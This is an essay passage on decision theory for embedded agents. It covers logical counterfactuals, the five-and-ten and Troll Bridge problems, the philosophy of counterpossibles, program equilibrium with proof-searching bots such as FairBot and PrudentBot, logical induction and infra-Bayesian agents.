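In the LessWrong discussion, Wei Dai did not want to give up the word "rational", because he saw rationality as a core part of the question of what one should do. Until someone had ruled out a more elegant account, on which people should always do what is rational, he was unwilling to accept that they should force their future selves to be irrational. Schmied agreed that his own framing was not the final truth and defended it as a way to start a conversation. In a later sequence of posts, *Decision theory and metaphysics*, Schmied argues that the forum's full view does require metaphysical commitments, and that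 they are true.

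## Logical counterfactuals and counterpossibles

Under functional decision theory, an agent compares her options by supposing that her decision function returns each one in turn. The function returns only one of them, so her other suppositions are mathematically false. On the forums, people call such a supposition a *logical counterfactual*. Philosophers have a separate debate, older than LessWrong, about *counterpossibles*. These are conditionals with an impossible "if" part, such as "if 7 were even, it would be divisible by 2".

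Any agent that knows its own program can run into this difficulty, whether or not it uses FDT, as Demski and Garrabrant explain in *Embedded Agency* (2019). They imagine Alexei, who plays a video game from outside it, so he can treat the game as a function from button presses to scores and look for the presses that score best. Emmy, a robot, is part of the world she is trying to improve, and her choice is one more fact about that world. If she is a deterministic program and can work out that she will do A, then when she asks what would happen if she did B, she is supposing that a computation has a different output from the one it actually has.

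Conditional probability doesn't help her. If she is certain that she won't do B, then P(B) = 0, and the probability of a good outcome given B is

P(good | B) = P(good and B) / P(B) = 0/0

which is undefined. Demski and Garrabrant do not predict that real machines will break down in this way. They think the case shows that researchers are working with the wrong basic concepts of agency.

### The five-and-ten problem

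An agent can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill, and cares only about money. The agent and its world are two short programs, A and U, which can refer to each other's source code. U returns the value of whichever bill the agent takes. A spends a long time looking for a proof of some sentence of the form

(A = 5 → U = x) and (A = 10 → U = y)

where x is greater than y. If it finds one, it takes the $5. Otherwise it takes the $10.

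If the search is long enough, the agent always takes the $5, even though one would expect the search to fail because no sensible proof could show that the smaller bill is worth more.

The reason is a theorem that Martin Löb proved in 1955. The logician Leon Henkin had asked whether a sentence that amounts to "this sentence is provable" is provable. Löb showed that if a system of arithmetic can prove "if P is provable, then P is true", it can also prove P. The system can therefore prove this kind of conditional only for sentences that it can prove anyway. An essay in Inference explains why this is surprising. If the axioms are sound, everything provable is true, so one might expect the system to be able to prove the conditional for any sentence.

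Now let P be the sentence "if the agent takes $5 it gets $5, and if it takes $10 it gets $0".

1. Suppose that P is provable. The agent will find a proof and take the $5.
2. It then gets $5, so the first half of P is true.
3. It does not take the $10. In logic, "if A then B" is true whenever A is false, so the second half of P is true too.
4. Therefore, if P is provable, P is true. The agent's own system of arithmetic can prove this by going through steps 1 to 3.
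5. By Löb's theorem, the system can prove P. The agent finds the proof and takes the $5.

Demski and Garrabrant call this a *spurious proof*. The agent refuses the $10 because it has proved that taking it would yield nothing, which is true only because the agent refuses it. The proof contains no logical error, so the agent would not find one by thinking for longer. Readers still find this hard to accept. The LessWrong post *Question/Issue with the 5/10 Problem* was written by someone who had been "struggling with the validity of this argument".

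The obvious repairs only partly work. An agent that tries the shortest proofs first will take the $10 here because U is so simple. But replacing U with an equivalent program that is harder to analyse makes the shortest proof spurious again.

Making the agent slightly unsure of its own behaviour is not enough either. Suppose it almost always goes left, and knows that it would go right only if a cosmic ray had damaged its circuits. It expects going right to be a disaster because a damaged agent would do other harmful things. That expectation can keep it going left even though it has learned nothing about the path on the right.

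A designer can also make the agent try each act at random from time to time, so that it learns from experience. But an act may have different results as a rare accident than as a settled policy. Demski and Garrabrant imagine a woman applying to be a security guard, whose interviewer can read her source code. A random theft might do her little harm, since the interviewer may not foresee it or may excuse it as a one-off, but she would lose the job if she had a settled policy of stealing.

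Soares and Fallenstein, in *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, found the same flaw in a procedure that gives advice to other programs. In their example, a program can return High, Med or Low, worth 3, 2 and 1, but it always returns Low. The procedure looks for a proof that some option leads to 3. The program provably never returns Med, and anything follows from a falsehood, so if the procedure considers Med before High, it finds a proof that Med leads to 3 and recommends Med.

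The procedure does better when it analyses itself. If it could prove that it would not take some act, it could also prove that this act leads to the best outcome, and it would then take that act or another that it could prove equally good. Forum writers have made this an explicit *chicken rule*, under which an agent that can prove it won't do something does it at once. As long as its logic is consistent, an agent with this rule can never prove what it will do, which blocks the usual spurious proofs.

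### Troll Bridge

Abram Demski's LessWrong post *Troll Bridge* describes a case in which this protection fails. Demski credits the results to Sam Eisenstat. An agent can cross a bridge, which is worth 10 if the bridge stays intact, or take another route, which is worth 0. If the agent crosses and its system of arithmetic is inconsistent, a troll blows up the bridge and the agent gets −10. The agent takes the act with the highest payoff it can prove.

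Suppose the agent crosses, even though it can prove that crossing leads to −10. It would cross only if it had also proved that crossing leads to something better. These two results are incompatible, and since the agent does cross, its arithmetic must be inconsistent. So the troll blows up the bridge, and the payoff is −10. Thus, if the agent can prove that crossing leads to −10, crossing does lead to −10. By Löb's theorem, the agent can prove that crossing leads to −10, so it takes the other route.

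Staying off the bridge is understandable, because the agent acts only on proofs and a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency. But Demski is troubled by the agent's certainty that the bridge would explode, as if crossing could make arithmetic inconsistent.

The agent's mistake is plainer when it reasons with probabilities. Its chicken rule is now to cross if it gives crossing a probability of zero, and the troll blows up the bridge only if the agent crosses for that reason. If the explosion meant a loss of only 0.000001, a sensible agent would cross unless it was more than 99.99999% sure that its own reasoning was unsound. But a similar proof convinces this agent that crossing would certainly set off the explosion, so it stays away however small the loss. Demski adds that an agent that learns from repeated crossings might collect its 10 for a long time, then discover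 the proof and stop crossing.

One commenter thought the agent was reasonable, because it would have to prove that crossing is a good idea before it crossed. That would mean proving its own consistency, which only an inconsistent system can do. Demski replied that a chess player can't tell that a move is insane until they have worked out its consequences, so they shouldn't start by assuming that they would be insane to make it and would therefore play the rest of the game badly. He conceded that such cases are rare and that this one may be too hard.

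The five-and-ten problem gives designers a reason to adopt the chicken rule, but Troll Bridge shows that the rule allows another bad proof of the same type. Demski also compares inconsistency in Troll Bridge to the lesion in the smoking lesion problem, because inconsistency both makes the agent cross and triggers the harm. In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*, he concludes that EDT's conditional probabilities are the right counterfactuals after all, but still calls Troll Bridge "real and concerning".

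### Impossible worlds

Philosophers came to the subject by studying what "if" means. On the standard account, due to Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis, "if A were the case, B would be the case" is true when B holds in the possible worlds most like ours where A holds. If A is impossible, there are no such worlds, and the conditional counts as true whatever B is. "If 7 were even, it would be divisible by 2" is then true, but so is "if 7 were even, it would not be divisible by 2". This would make FDT unusable. If an agent's function in fact returns one-boxing, it could not have returned two-boxing, so it would be true both that box B would be empty if the function returned two-boxing and that box B would be full if it did.

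Timothy Williamson accepts that all counterpossibles are true. In one of his examples, if 5 + 7 were 13, then 5 + 6 would be 12, and after eleven more steps of this kind 0 would be 1. Once someone has reasoned that far, it is hard to say which further conclusions she should resist. Williamson thinks people judge some counterpossibles false because they habitually reject "if A, then B" once they have accepted "if A, then not B". This habit is reliable as long as A is possible.

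Many philosophers disagree. Daniel Nolan argued in 1997 that we should add *impossible worlds*, which represent ways things could not have been, and look at the closest ones when A is impossible. Francesco Berto, Rohan French, Graham Priest and David Ripley answered Williamson's objections to such views in 2018. Briggs, in *Counterpossible Triviality, Potentiality, and Actuality*, points out that some counterpossibles seem to express substantial scientific truths, and others substantial scientific falsehoods.

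Matthias Jenny's examples, also from 2018, are the closest to the forums' concerns because they are about computation. No algorithm can decide which formulas of elementary logic are valid. Jenny argues that if there were one, there would also be an algorithm for deciding which programs eventually halt, but that it is false that there would be one for deciding every question of arithmetic. Jenny also argues that computability theorists rely on this difference. They can say what follows from the impossible supposition because they have an exact theory of which problems reduce to which others. Nobody has a comparable theory of how one agent's decision function bears on another's.

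Causal decision theorists have a related problem. If the laws of nature are deterministic, you could have acted differently only if the past or the laws had been different. Arif Ahmed has used this to argue that causal decision theorists cannot rationally bet on deterministic laws. *Law-Abiding Causal Decision Theory* proposes two solutions. One adds impossible worlds to the standard account, and the other describes the bet with *rigid designators*, terms that pick out the same thing in every world.

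### What a decision theorist would still need

Impossible worlds let an agent suppose that her function returns two-boxing without accepting every other falsehood. She still needs to know how likely each outcome would be and which facts to keep fixed.

Soares and Fallenstein give a useful example. In a prisoner's dilemma, two cooperators get 2 each, two defectors get 1 each, and a lone defector gets 3 while the other player gets 0. The opponent does what the agent does 80% of the time and the opposite otherwise. If the agent's supposition about her own algorithm carries over to the opponent in the right proportion, then

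V(cooperate) = 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 0 = 1.6

V(defect) = 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.4

and she should cooperate. If the opponent matched her less than 75% of the time, she should defect. It is therefore not enough for her to know that "if I cooperated, the opponent might too" is true in some non-trivial sense.

To get a figure like 80% from a description of the world, the agent has to recognise her own algorithm in the opponent, even if it is disguised or in another programming language. She then needs a rule for how a change in one algorithm affects others that only resemble it. Soares and Fallenstein had no method for either step, and they were not sure that a satisfactory general method exists.

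*Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents* (Kocurek 2024) surveys the accounts philosophers could offer. Some rank impossible worlds by their similarity to ours. Others add nodes to causal graphs for facts that could not have been otherwise, much as FDT does. A third group, which includes Kocurek's own work, treats an impossible supposition as a shift in what one's words mean. Kocurek doubts that any single ranking or graph will suit every problem, and suggests that artificial agents could learn which ones serve them best. That might work in practice, but Kocurek admits that it would be more satisfying to know how an agent should judge the probability of a counterpossible.

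### Schwarz's worries and MacAskill's arithmetic

Schwarz knew of no good model for supposing the impossible, and his referee report gives three reasons to think that FDT needs one.

The first comes from proof by contradiction. To show that there is no largest prime, a mathematician supposes that there is one and derives consequences until she reaches a prime larger than the largest. She accepts that each step would be true if there were a largest prime, including the contradiction at the end. If all supposing works like this, then if FDT recommended two-boxing, the second box would be empty, would contain a million dollars, and would contain a round square.

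A defender of impossible worlds can answer that proof by contradiction is a special case, in which people apply every rule of logic until they reach a contradiction. Outside proofs, people are more selective about which rules they apply. Soares and Fallenstein observe that if P were equal to NP (roughly, if computers could quickly solve every problem whose solutions they can quickly check), the cryptography that protects the internet would fail. This would still seem right even if someone proved that P and NP differ. The example shows that people do tell good counterpossibles from bad ones, but it doesn't show what rule they use.

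His second worry is that the agent's probabilities will violate the laws of probability. While she supposes that her function returns two-boxing, she presumably stays certain of the axioms of arithmetic, since otherwise she could not even rely on 0 and 1 being different. But if the function really returns one-boxing, elementary facts of this kind entail that it does not return two-boxing. She is then certain of these facts and also of something they rule out, which those laws forbid.

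Kocurek replies that this confuses the agent's language with the theorist's. An intuitionist logician does not accept "A or not-A" for every sentence A, yet a theorist can describe her beliefs with ordinary probabilities by keeping the logician's "not" separate from the theorist's own. Similarly, an agent who supposes an impossibility may be certain of a sentence she writes as "A and not-A", while every contradiction in the theorist's language keeps a probability of zero. This seems to answer Schwarz on coherence, but it does not settle which reinterpretation the agent should choose from what Kocurek says is a vast range.

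Schwarz's third worry is about how much else changes when an agent supposes that FDT returns a different output. Philosophers understand fairly well how to suppose that a particular event had gone differently at a particular time, but "FDT returns this output for this input" is not about any particular time or place. Say FDT recommends B in one problem and B′ in another. If an agent supposes that it recommends A in the first, it is unclear whether she may assume that it still recommends B′ in the second. If she may not, she could end up choosing an act because of the benefits of a different act in a different problem.

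FDT's formula suggests an answer. The agent sets the output for one input only, and her other outputs change only if her graph has arrows leading to them. But Yudkowsky and Soares want to keep some of these arrows. In one of their examples, an agent would gain the equivalent of $1,000,000 from getting fit, which takes a few dozen visits to the gym, and $1,000 from skipping a visit. Under FDT she goes, because next week's decision is so similar to this week's that she should expect to make it the same way. Some outputs therefore have to change together and others have to stay fixed, and it is not clear who decides which outputs do which.

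MacAskill made a more vivid objection in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*. Yudkowsky and Soares had described two calculators computing 6288 + 1048, and he tried to imagine the closest world in which the answer is not 7336. The laws of nature depend on mathematics, so either mathematics as a whole is different there or every mathematical statement is true. In either case he pictured a world without atoms or electrons, and so without anything of value. He would picture the same kind of world if he supposed that FDT returned a different output from its actual one.

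If he is right, FDT has the five-and-ten problem in another form. The agent would evaluate the function's actual output in a normal world and every alternative in a worthless one, so any choice, however bad, would look best to an agent who was already going to make it.

Yudkowsky and Soares can reply that they never asked anyone to find the closest world. They describe an agent's hypotheticals as tools, which can leave out a lot of detail. The agent changes her own output and whatever depends on it, and leaves physics alone. This removes the atomless worlds but again relies on the graph. They also argue that people already manage such reasoning, since mathematicians can consider the claim that the twin prime conjecture is false, even though either that claim or its opposite is probably contradictory. But these mathematicians do not know which one is false, whereas an agent who understands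 FDT may be almost certain what it recommends and must still suppose the opposite.

In June 2026, Bentham's Bulldog denied that any fact could settle how one necessary truth would differ if another did. He asked, for example, whether changing his algorithm would also change his brother's, or whether changing one version of the language model Claude would change the next. The pragmatic version of FDT offered in reply avoids the question by looking for useful matches between processes.

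### Supposing something possible instead

Schwarz wanted the agent to suppose instead that she is the kind of person who chooses the act. That supposition is contingent, because some possible agents choose the act, even if they don't follow FDT.

Kocurek develops this idea by distinguishing two readings of a counterfactual. Suppose the winning number in a lottery is 7. "If the winning number were even" can mean that the draw came out differently, which is possible, or that the number 7 was even, which is impossible. "If my decision algorithm returned two-boxing" is ambiguous in the same way. On the first reading, the agent imagines having a different algorithm. Kocurek, who accepts CDT, argues that this reading is enough to produce FDT's intended verdicts in Newcomb's problem, the smoking lesion and Death in Damascus. It also suits people, who seldom know what their decision algorithm is.

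The impossible reading matters only if the agent is certain which function she implements and would stay certain whatever the function returned. This might be true of a decision theorist completely convinced of her own theory, or of a person after years of therapy or invasive brain scans. An artificial agent with access to its source code is a more plausible case. Even then, the assumption conflicts with Nolan's principle that every possible world is closer to ours than any impossible one. If the agent could have had a different program, worlds where it does should count as closer than impossible worlds where its actual function returns something else.

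The suggestion has a drawback for FDT. In Newcomb's problem and Death in Damascus, the predictor has learned about this particular agent, so if she had been different, the prediction would have been too. But Yudkowsky and Soares also want to connect agents who arrived at the same decision theory independently, perhaps on opposite sides of the universe. If one of them had used a different algorithm, there is no obvious reason the other would have.

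Demski and Garrabrant raise a more basic difficulty. People studying the five-and-ten problem from outside can easily see that a different program would have taken the $10, because they have already divided the world into an agent and a gap where the agent goes. Making that division is "most of the work", and Emmy has to do it from inside the world.

### How much of the problem is shared

Both debates are about how a false mathematical claim can have some consequences without having all of them. The five-and-ten agent uses a conditional that is true whenever its "if" part is false, while the standard philosophical conditional is true whenever its "if" part is impossible. With either one, an agent who knows she won't take an option can draw any conclusion about taking it.

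But the forums' problem also involves self-reference. The five-and-ten agent makes its conclusion true by acting on it, whereas 7 is odd whatever anyone concludes about it. A theory of impossible worlds does not by itself explain how to prevent the agent from doing this. Philosophers want to know what counterpossibles mean. Even if Williamson is right that every counterpossible in English is true, a designer could still give her machine some other way of comparing options.

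Forum researchers have known about the philosophical debate for years but have made little use of it. Soares and Fallenstein use the word "counterpossible" in their title and quote the philosopher Daniel Cohen on the importance of the problem. Yudkowsky and Soares refer readers to six works on the subject, by Jonathan Bennett, Lewis, Cohen, Jens Christian Bjerring, Sara Bernstein, and Berit Brogaard with Joe Salerno. They cite neither Nolan nor Timothy Williamson. Demski and Garrabrant write that the need for impossible suppositions "rules out most existing accounts of counterfactual reasoning", but they cite none of the literature on counterpossibles.

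Kocurek's paper, in the proceedings of an Amsterdam conference, does connect the two literatures. It cites Nolan and Berto et al. alongside Yudkowsky and Soares, Schwarz, and MacAskill.

Some forum researchers have since moved towards agents that reason with probabilities. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) study when an agent would preserve its own properties over time. Earlier work on this question required agents to prove that their actions met some standard, which Löb's theorem made difficult. The new results cover agents that maximise expected utility, including several updateless ones.

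The forum post *Getting Unstuck on Counterfactuals* gives a more ordinary reason why so little has moved between the forums and academic philosophy. Its author had concluded he should probably look into the philosophical literature, but got busy with a web development job, an internship and running a fellowship in Sydney.

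## Forum results stated as theorems

In the five-and-ten problem, Löb's theorem leads an agent to take the smaller bill. In 2010 Vladimir Slepnev, who posts on LessWrong as cousin_it, used the same theorem to make two programs cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma. Versions of his result have since appeared at an AI workshop and in a logic journal. A later result from the same circle, about how to form beliefs about unproved mathematical statements, appeared at a conference on rationality and knowledge.

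### Programs that read each other's code

Suppose two players each write a program to play a prisoner's dilemma for them, and each program receives the other's source code before it moves. In the version Caspar Oesterheld describes in an interview with Filan (2026), *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*, a program can either give the other player $3 or take $1 for its own player. Each player gets $3 if both programs give and $1 if both take. If only one program takes, its player gets $4 and the other player gets nothing.

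One simple program gives if the other program's code is identical to its own, and otherwise takes. If your opponent submits this program, you get $3 by submitting it too, and at most $1 by submitting anything else. It is therefore a Nash equilibrium for both players to submit it, since neither can gain by changing only her own choice.

Preston McAfee described such a program in 1984, and J. V. Howard described another in 1988. LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues (2014), in *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma via Löb's Theorem*, say the two worked independently. McAfee wrote his program as a formula of recursion theory, the mathematics of computable functions, and Howard wrote his in BASIC, so the programs would have defected against each other. Moshe Tennenholtz published the result again in 2004 and called it *program equilibrium*. Oesterheld thinks people reinvented the set-up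 about three times after the first proposal, so academics were missing each other's work too.

Forum members also found the copying trick for themselves. In *Reformalizing PD*, a LessWrong discussion, one program checks whether the other's code begins with the same text as its own. Slepnev wanted a less fragile test, because an AI built by humans and one built by aliens would share no text. In *AI cooperation in practice*, he asked what would happen if each program searched all proofs up to some enormous length and cooperated if it found a proof that both programs would make the same move. He thought they would cooperate, but warned that he had been studying the relevant logic for only four days.

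He had also set an easier puzzle about a single program that returns 1 if it finds a proof that it will return 1, and otherwise returns 0. Several readers wrongly expected it to return 0. One commenter complained that "technically illiterate" criticisms were getting more votes than the correct replies, though the scores later improved. Other readers checked the proof, and one suggested that each program could hand its proof to the other, since checking a proof is much easier than finding one.

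Slepnev learned about Tennenholtz's paper only in 2012. In *AI cooperation is already studied in academia as “program equilibrium”*, he explains that he had searched the literature with the wrong keywords. The mathematician Patrick LaVictoire had also searched at his request and found nothing. Slepnev then came across a 2009 paper by Lance Fortnow, probably while looking for work on decisions with limited computing time. Fortnow's paper also contained an analogue of another forum member's idea. Slepnev called this a "mini-crisis of faith" that gave him a new appreciation of academia. A reader pointed out that people inside a research community seldom have this problem, because a colleague can tell them what their idea is called.

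That year Slepnev also posted part of a draft paper, *Loebian cooperation version 2*. Its first theorem is the equilibrium between exact copies. The sections he posted include a full proof but don't mention Tennenholtz. By the following summer, the forum group knew about the earlier work. In his announcement, *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, LaVictoire wrote that people had known about the copying program since at least the 1980s, and the paper itself cites McAfee, Howard, Tennenholtz and Fortnow.

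### Why two proof-searching programs cooperate

That paper, *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014), studies a program called FairBot, which cooperates if a standard system of arithmetic can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. Suppose two people have each written a FairBot in their own way. Let A be the sentence "the first program cooperates with the second", and let B be "the second program cooperates with the first".

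1. If B is provable, the first program cooperates. If A is provable, the second does. The system can prove both facts by examining the code.
2. Suppose that "A and B" is provable. Then A is provable, and so is B.
3. By step 1, both programs cooperate, so "A and B" is true.
4. The system can follow this reasoning, so it can prove that if "A and B" is provable, then "A and B" is true.
5. By Löb's theorem, the system can prove "A and B". Each program's condition is met, and both cooperate.

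A similar argument does not show that both programs defect, because a FairBot defects only when there is no proof of cooperation. To prove defection, the system would have to prove that some sentence has no proof, which amounts to proving its own consistency. As in Troll Bridge, a consistent system cannot do that.

Barasz and colleagues credit this theorem to Slepnev, but they cite an unpublished draft and leave his 2010 post out of their bibliography. The program in that post looks for a proof that the two players' moves match, rather than a proof that the opponent cooperates. *Is there only one FairBot?* shows that the two conditions are equivalent.

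FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it, provided the arithmetic is sound. However, it also cooperates with CooperateBot, which cooperates with everyone, even though it could defect and take the extra dollar at no risk. Barasz and colleagues think this is a serious fault because so many things in the world behave like CooperateBot. If you have a cold, the virus could mutate into something that puts you in hospital. It almost certainly won't, but nobody thinks you should help it spread to your friends in return.

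The improved program, PrudentBot, also requires a proof that its opponent would defect against DefectBot, which always defects. It looks for this proof in a stronger system, which adds the axiom that the original system is consistent. Without that axiom, PrudentBot could not cooperate with a copy of itself. The copy defects against DefectBot because there is no proof that DefectBot will cooperate, and the original system can't prove that no such proof exists.

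### Searches that end

A real program has to stop searching for proofs at some point, so the argument needs a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length. Slepnev's draft states one but leaves its proof for later. Critch (2016) proved a general version and used it to show that programs with limited resources can cooperate. The result relies on the fact that large numbers take little space to write down. A limit of a million symbols takes only seven digits to write, so a short proof can describe a program with a very high limit. If the limit is high enough, the whole argument fits within it.

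The *Journal of Symbolic Logic* published the final version, *A Parametric, Resource-Bounded Generalization of Löb's Theorem, and a Robust Cooperation Criterion* (2019). Machine-learning researchers have used the basic argument too. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) derives FairBot's cooperation in an appendix.

A program could also predict its opponent by running it. But if both programs do this, each simulates the other simulating it, without end, and neither ever moves. Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, solves this with a program that cooperates with a small probability ε and otherwise simulates its opponent playing against it and copies the opponent's move. When two copies play each other, each simulation has probability ε of ending the chain by cooperating. With ε = 0.05, the chain is 20 programs long on average. Each program copies the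 cooperation of the one it simulated, so both players cooperate.

With the payoffs above, suppose your program faces this one and cooperates with probability q. Its opponent cooperates with probability ε + (1 − ε)q, so your expected payoff is

3 × (ε + (1 − ε)q) + (1 − q)

If ε = 0.05, you get $3 by always cooperating and $1.15 by always defecting. Cooperation is best whenever ε is below two-thirds.

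| Program | Exact copy | Same program, rewritten | CooperateBot | DefectBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy-matching program | Cooperates | Defects | Defects | Defects |
| FairBot | Cooperates | Cooperates | Cooperates | Defects |
| PrudentBot | Cooperates | Cooperates | Defects | Defects |
| Oesterheld's program | Cooperates | Cooperates | Cooperates | Usually defects |

Oesterheld's article appeared in *Theory and Decision*, which had published Howard's thirty years earlier. This idea also had a forum history. In a footnote, Oesterheld credits a comment by Jessica Taylor that describes nearly the same program. An apparently older comment, which the article does not cite, also describes it.

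*Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, a 2025 paper by Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, gives a practical reason to prefer simulation. If the opponent is a large neural network, it may be impossible to prove anything about its output. Tennenholtz had shown that program equilibria can produce any outcome in which each player gets at least what she could guarantee herself. But Cooper and colleagues prove that programs relying on simulation can't achieve all of these outcomes unless they share a source of random numbers.

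### What the cooperation theorems leave open

Critch posted the preprint of his theorem in February 2016, and the journal published the article online in April 2019. Levinstein and Soares's defence of FDT took about as long to get from workshop paper to journal. Critch's theorem should have been easier to publish than a theory of rational choice, because a referee can check it without having any opinion on Newcomb's problem.

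The theorems also don't show which theory of choice is correct. Barasz and colleagues say that alternatives to CDT and EDT inspired their work, and that playing against a program that has read your code is analogous to Newcomb's problem. But a causal decision theorist can endorse submitting a FairBot, because her opponent's program reads the code she submits and so her choice of program causes its response. This is like binding oneself before the predictor arrives, which both camps already recommend. Barasz and colleagues answer "In a word, no, not yet" when they ask whether their results mean that rational agents will cooperate in a single prisoner's dilemma.

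The technical work also lacks a formal definition of robustness. FairBot's main advantage over the copying program is that it is robust, meaning that it doesn't depend on how people write their code. Both programs are Nash equilibria, so that concept doesn't capture the difference. Slepnev noticed the difficulty in 2012. Suppose a "minor change" to a program is one that leaves its behaviour the same against every opponent. Rewriting the copying program changes how it behaves towards the original, so a rewrite isn't minor, and the program survives all minor changes by definition. Oesterheld told Filan that when he and his co-authors presented their 2025 paper, a game theorist found it strange that they had no formal definition of robustness. Oesterheld agreed that robustness remains an intuitive notion.

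Barasz and colleagues come closest to the kind of exact condition that Yudkowsky and Soares needed for their "fair" problems. They define "modal agents", whose moves depend only on what is provable about their opponents' moves, and prove that such agents treat any two provably equivalent programs alike. FairBot and PrudentBot are modal agents, but the copying program is not. The condition doesn't produce a best agent, because if two modal agents ever behave differently towards another modal agent, some modal agent cooperates with the first and defects against the second.

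The shorter version that LaVictoire and colleagues presented at a workshop in 2014 cuts more of the mathematics than the philosophy. It leaves out the theory of modal agents and the obstacles to finding a best one, but keeps the cold virus, the comparison with Newcomb's problem and most of the other philosophical discussion. The abstract of the 2019 journal article, by contrast, mentions theorem provers and Nash equilibria but not Newcomb's problem or how a rational agent should choose.

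### Uncertainty about mathematics

Dai's updateless agent needed a "mathematical intuition subroutine" to estimate the output of its own code before computing it. Philosophers had long known that standard probability theory offers no such thing, because it gives every logical truth a probability of 1, including theorems that nobody has proved yet. The statistician Leonard Savage complained in 1967 that, under this theory, someone betting on a remote digit of π would have to be certain of the right answer, even if working it out would cost more than the bet was worth.

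Ian Hacking replied the same year, in "Slightly More Realistic Personal Probability", that a person's probabilities should only have to respect the logical connections she knows about. Daniel Garber took up a narrower problem in 1983. Astronomers knew about the odd motion of Mercury's orbit long before Einstein explained it, so the motion itself could not raise their confidence in his theory. They learned instead that his theory entailed it. Garber let an agent be uncertain about such entailments by treating each one as a separate, unanalysed sentence, though the agent still knew all the truths of elementary propositional logic. In 2004, Haim Gaifman proposed that an agent with limited resources should be coherent only over the sentences and deductions she is working with.

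These proposals allow for uncertainty about mathematics, but they give much less guidance on which probabilities to adopt before a proof is found. Scott Garrabrant, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, Andrew Critch, Nate Soares and Jessica Taylor offered an answer in *Logical Induction*, a 2016 MIRI paper of more than a hundred pages. This time they knew the philosophers' work, and they cite Hacking and Gaifman.

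"Logical Induction" treats the agent's probabilities as prices in a market. On day n, a share in the sentence φ costs P_n(φ), between $0 and $1, and it pays $1 if φ is true and nothing if φ is false. A separate process keeps adding to a list of proved sentences. A trader is a rule that decides each day how many shares to buy or sell at the current prices, and its running time must grow no faster than some fixed power of n.

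Let T_i(φ) be the number of shares in φ that the trader buys on day i, with a negative number for sales. Let W be any way of assigning truth and falsehood to sentences that fits everything proved by day n, with W(φ) = 1 if φ comes out true and 0 if it comes out false. If W is correct, the trader's profit up to day n is

Σ T_i(φ) × (W(φ) − P_i(φ))

added up over all sentences and all days up to n. The trader *exploits* the market if this sum never falls below some fixed amount, whatever W and n may be, but has no upper limit. A market that no efficient trader can exploit is a *logical inductor*. The idea resembles the Dutch book, a set of bets that an agent accepts one by one but that together guarantee her a loss.

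For example, suppose a simple program prints a new sentence every day. All of the sentences are provable, but each proof takes a long time to arrive, and the market prices every new sentence at $0.60. A trader who bought a share every day would have more and more unsettled bets. Until the proofs arrived, all those sentences would be false in some W, so her possible losses would have no limit. A more careful trader buys one share, waits for the proof, collects her $1 and only then buys another. She makes $0.40 each round and never has more than one bet outstanding, so her profits grow without limit while she can never be more than $0.60 down.

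A market that keeps this price is therefore not a logical inductor. If a market is to avoid exploitation, its prices for such sentences must approach $1 on the day the sentences appear, long before their proofs do. If the sentences are instead claims that certain distant digits of π are 7, and no efficient method predicts those digits better than chance, the prices must approach $0.10.

Garrabrant and his co-authors prove that a computable logical inductor exists. They also prove that its prices converge, that the limits obey the laws of probability, and that it learns to predict its own prices accurately. Their algorithm considers a growing list of traders, limits how much each can lose, and searches every day for prices at which the traders together can make almost no profit. The search is far too slow for practical use.

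All these guarantees concern the long run. One could replace the first million days of prices with nonsense and still have a logical inductor, because a trader can make only a limited profit in that time. This is a weakness from Hacking's point of view, since he asked what a person may reasonably believe now.

A version of about 15 pages appeared in 2017 at TARK, a conference on rationality and knowledge that brings together computer scientists, economists and philosophers. Fortnow had presented his work on program equilibrium there in 2009. The short version's title, "A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience", uses the philosophers' name for the problem. Even so, philosophers don't seem to have come to prefer the market approach. Richard Pettigrew's Bayesian theory of logical ignorance, published in *Synthese* in 2021, builds on Hacking's suggestion instead.

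Forum writers have extended logical induction, which covers only beliefs, to choices between acts. As in the five-and-ten problem, an agent that makes choices may never test its pessimism about the options it rejects. Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer addressed this in "A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality", presented at TARK in 2023. Their agent faces an endless series of decisions and draws on competing hypotheses, each of which pairs a recommended act with a promised reward. It must test every efficiently computable hypothesis infinitely often and follow the ones whose recommendations deliver the promised reward. The paper frames the problem in game theory, with other players trying to predict the agent, and proves which strategies such agents can settle on when they play each other.

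### Infra-Bayesianism at a machine-learning workshop

Infra-Bayesianism is another attempt to describe agents whose world is too complicated for them to model fully. Vanessa Kosoy and a co-author who posts as Diffractor introduced it on LessWrong in 2020. When such an agent has no basis for assigning probabilities to some possibilities, it prepares for the worst of them. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* presents the first working version of such an agent, for simple problems in which the state never changes. The paper has 15 authors, 14 of them participants in a mentoring programme, and a workshop at the 2026 Reinforcement Learning Conference accepted it.

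Five of its 14 references are forum posts, which suggests that the workshop had no objection to unreviewed sources. The others are mostly work on machine learning and imprecise probability. They include Nozick's original article on Newcomb's problem, but no later philosophical work on it and nothing by Dai. Yet the agent shares an aim with Dai's theory, which is that the act it prefers after an observation should still fit the plan it preferred before. To achieve this, the agent keeps a record of what its policy would have earned in the possible histories that the observation rules out.

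Because the paper follows the machine-learning format, it includes experiments that measure how much reward is lost through this caution. In one experiment, an agent repeatedly chooses between two levers. In a "risky" world, the lever that gives a reward more often also carries a small chance of losing 1,000. When nearly all worlds were risky, an ordinary Bayesian agent that started out believing only 1% were risky suffered this loss in 65% of runs, compared with 4% for the infra-Bayesian agent. A Bayesian agent with the right starting probability did just as well as the infra-Bayesian one. When nearly all worlds were safe, the infra-Bayesian agent typically got about 40 units less expected reward than the best possible policy, while a Bayesian agent with accurate beliefs got 0.4 less.

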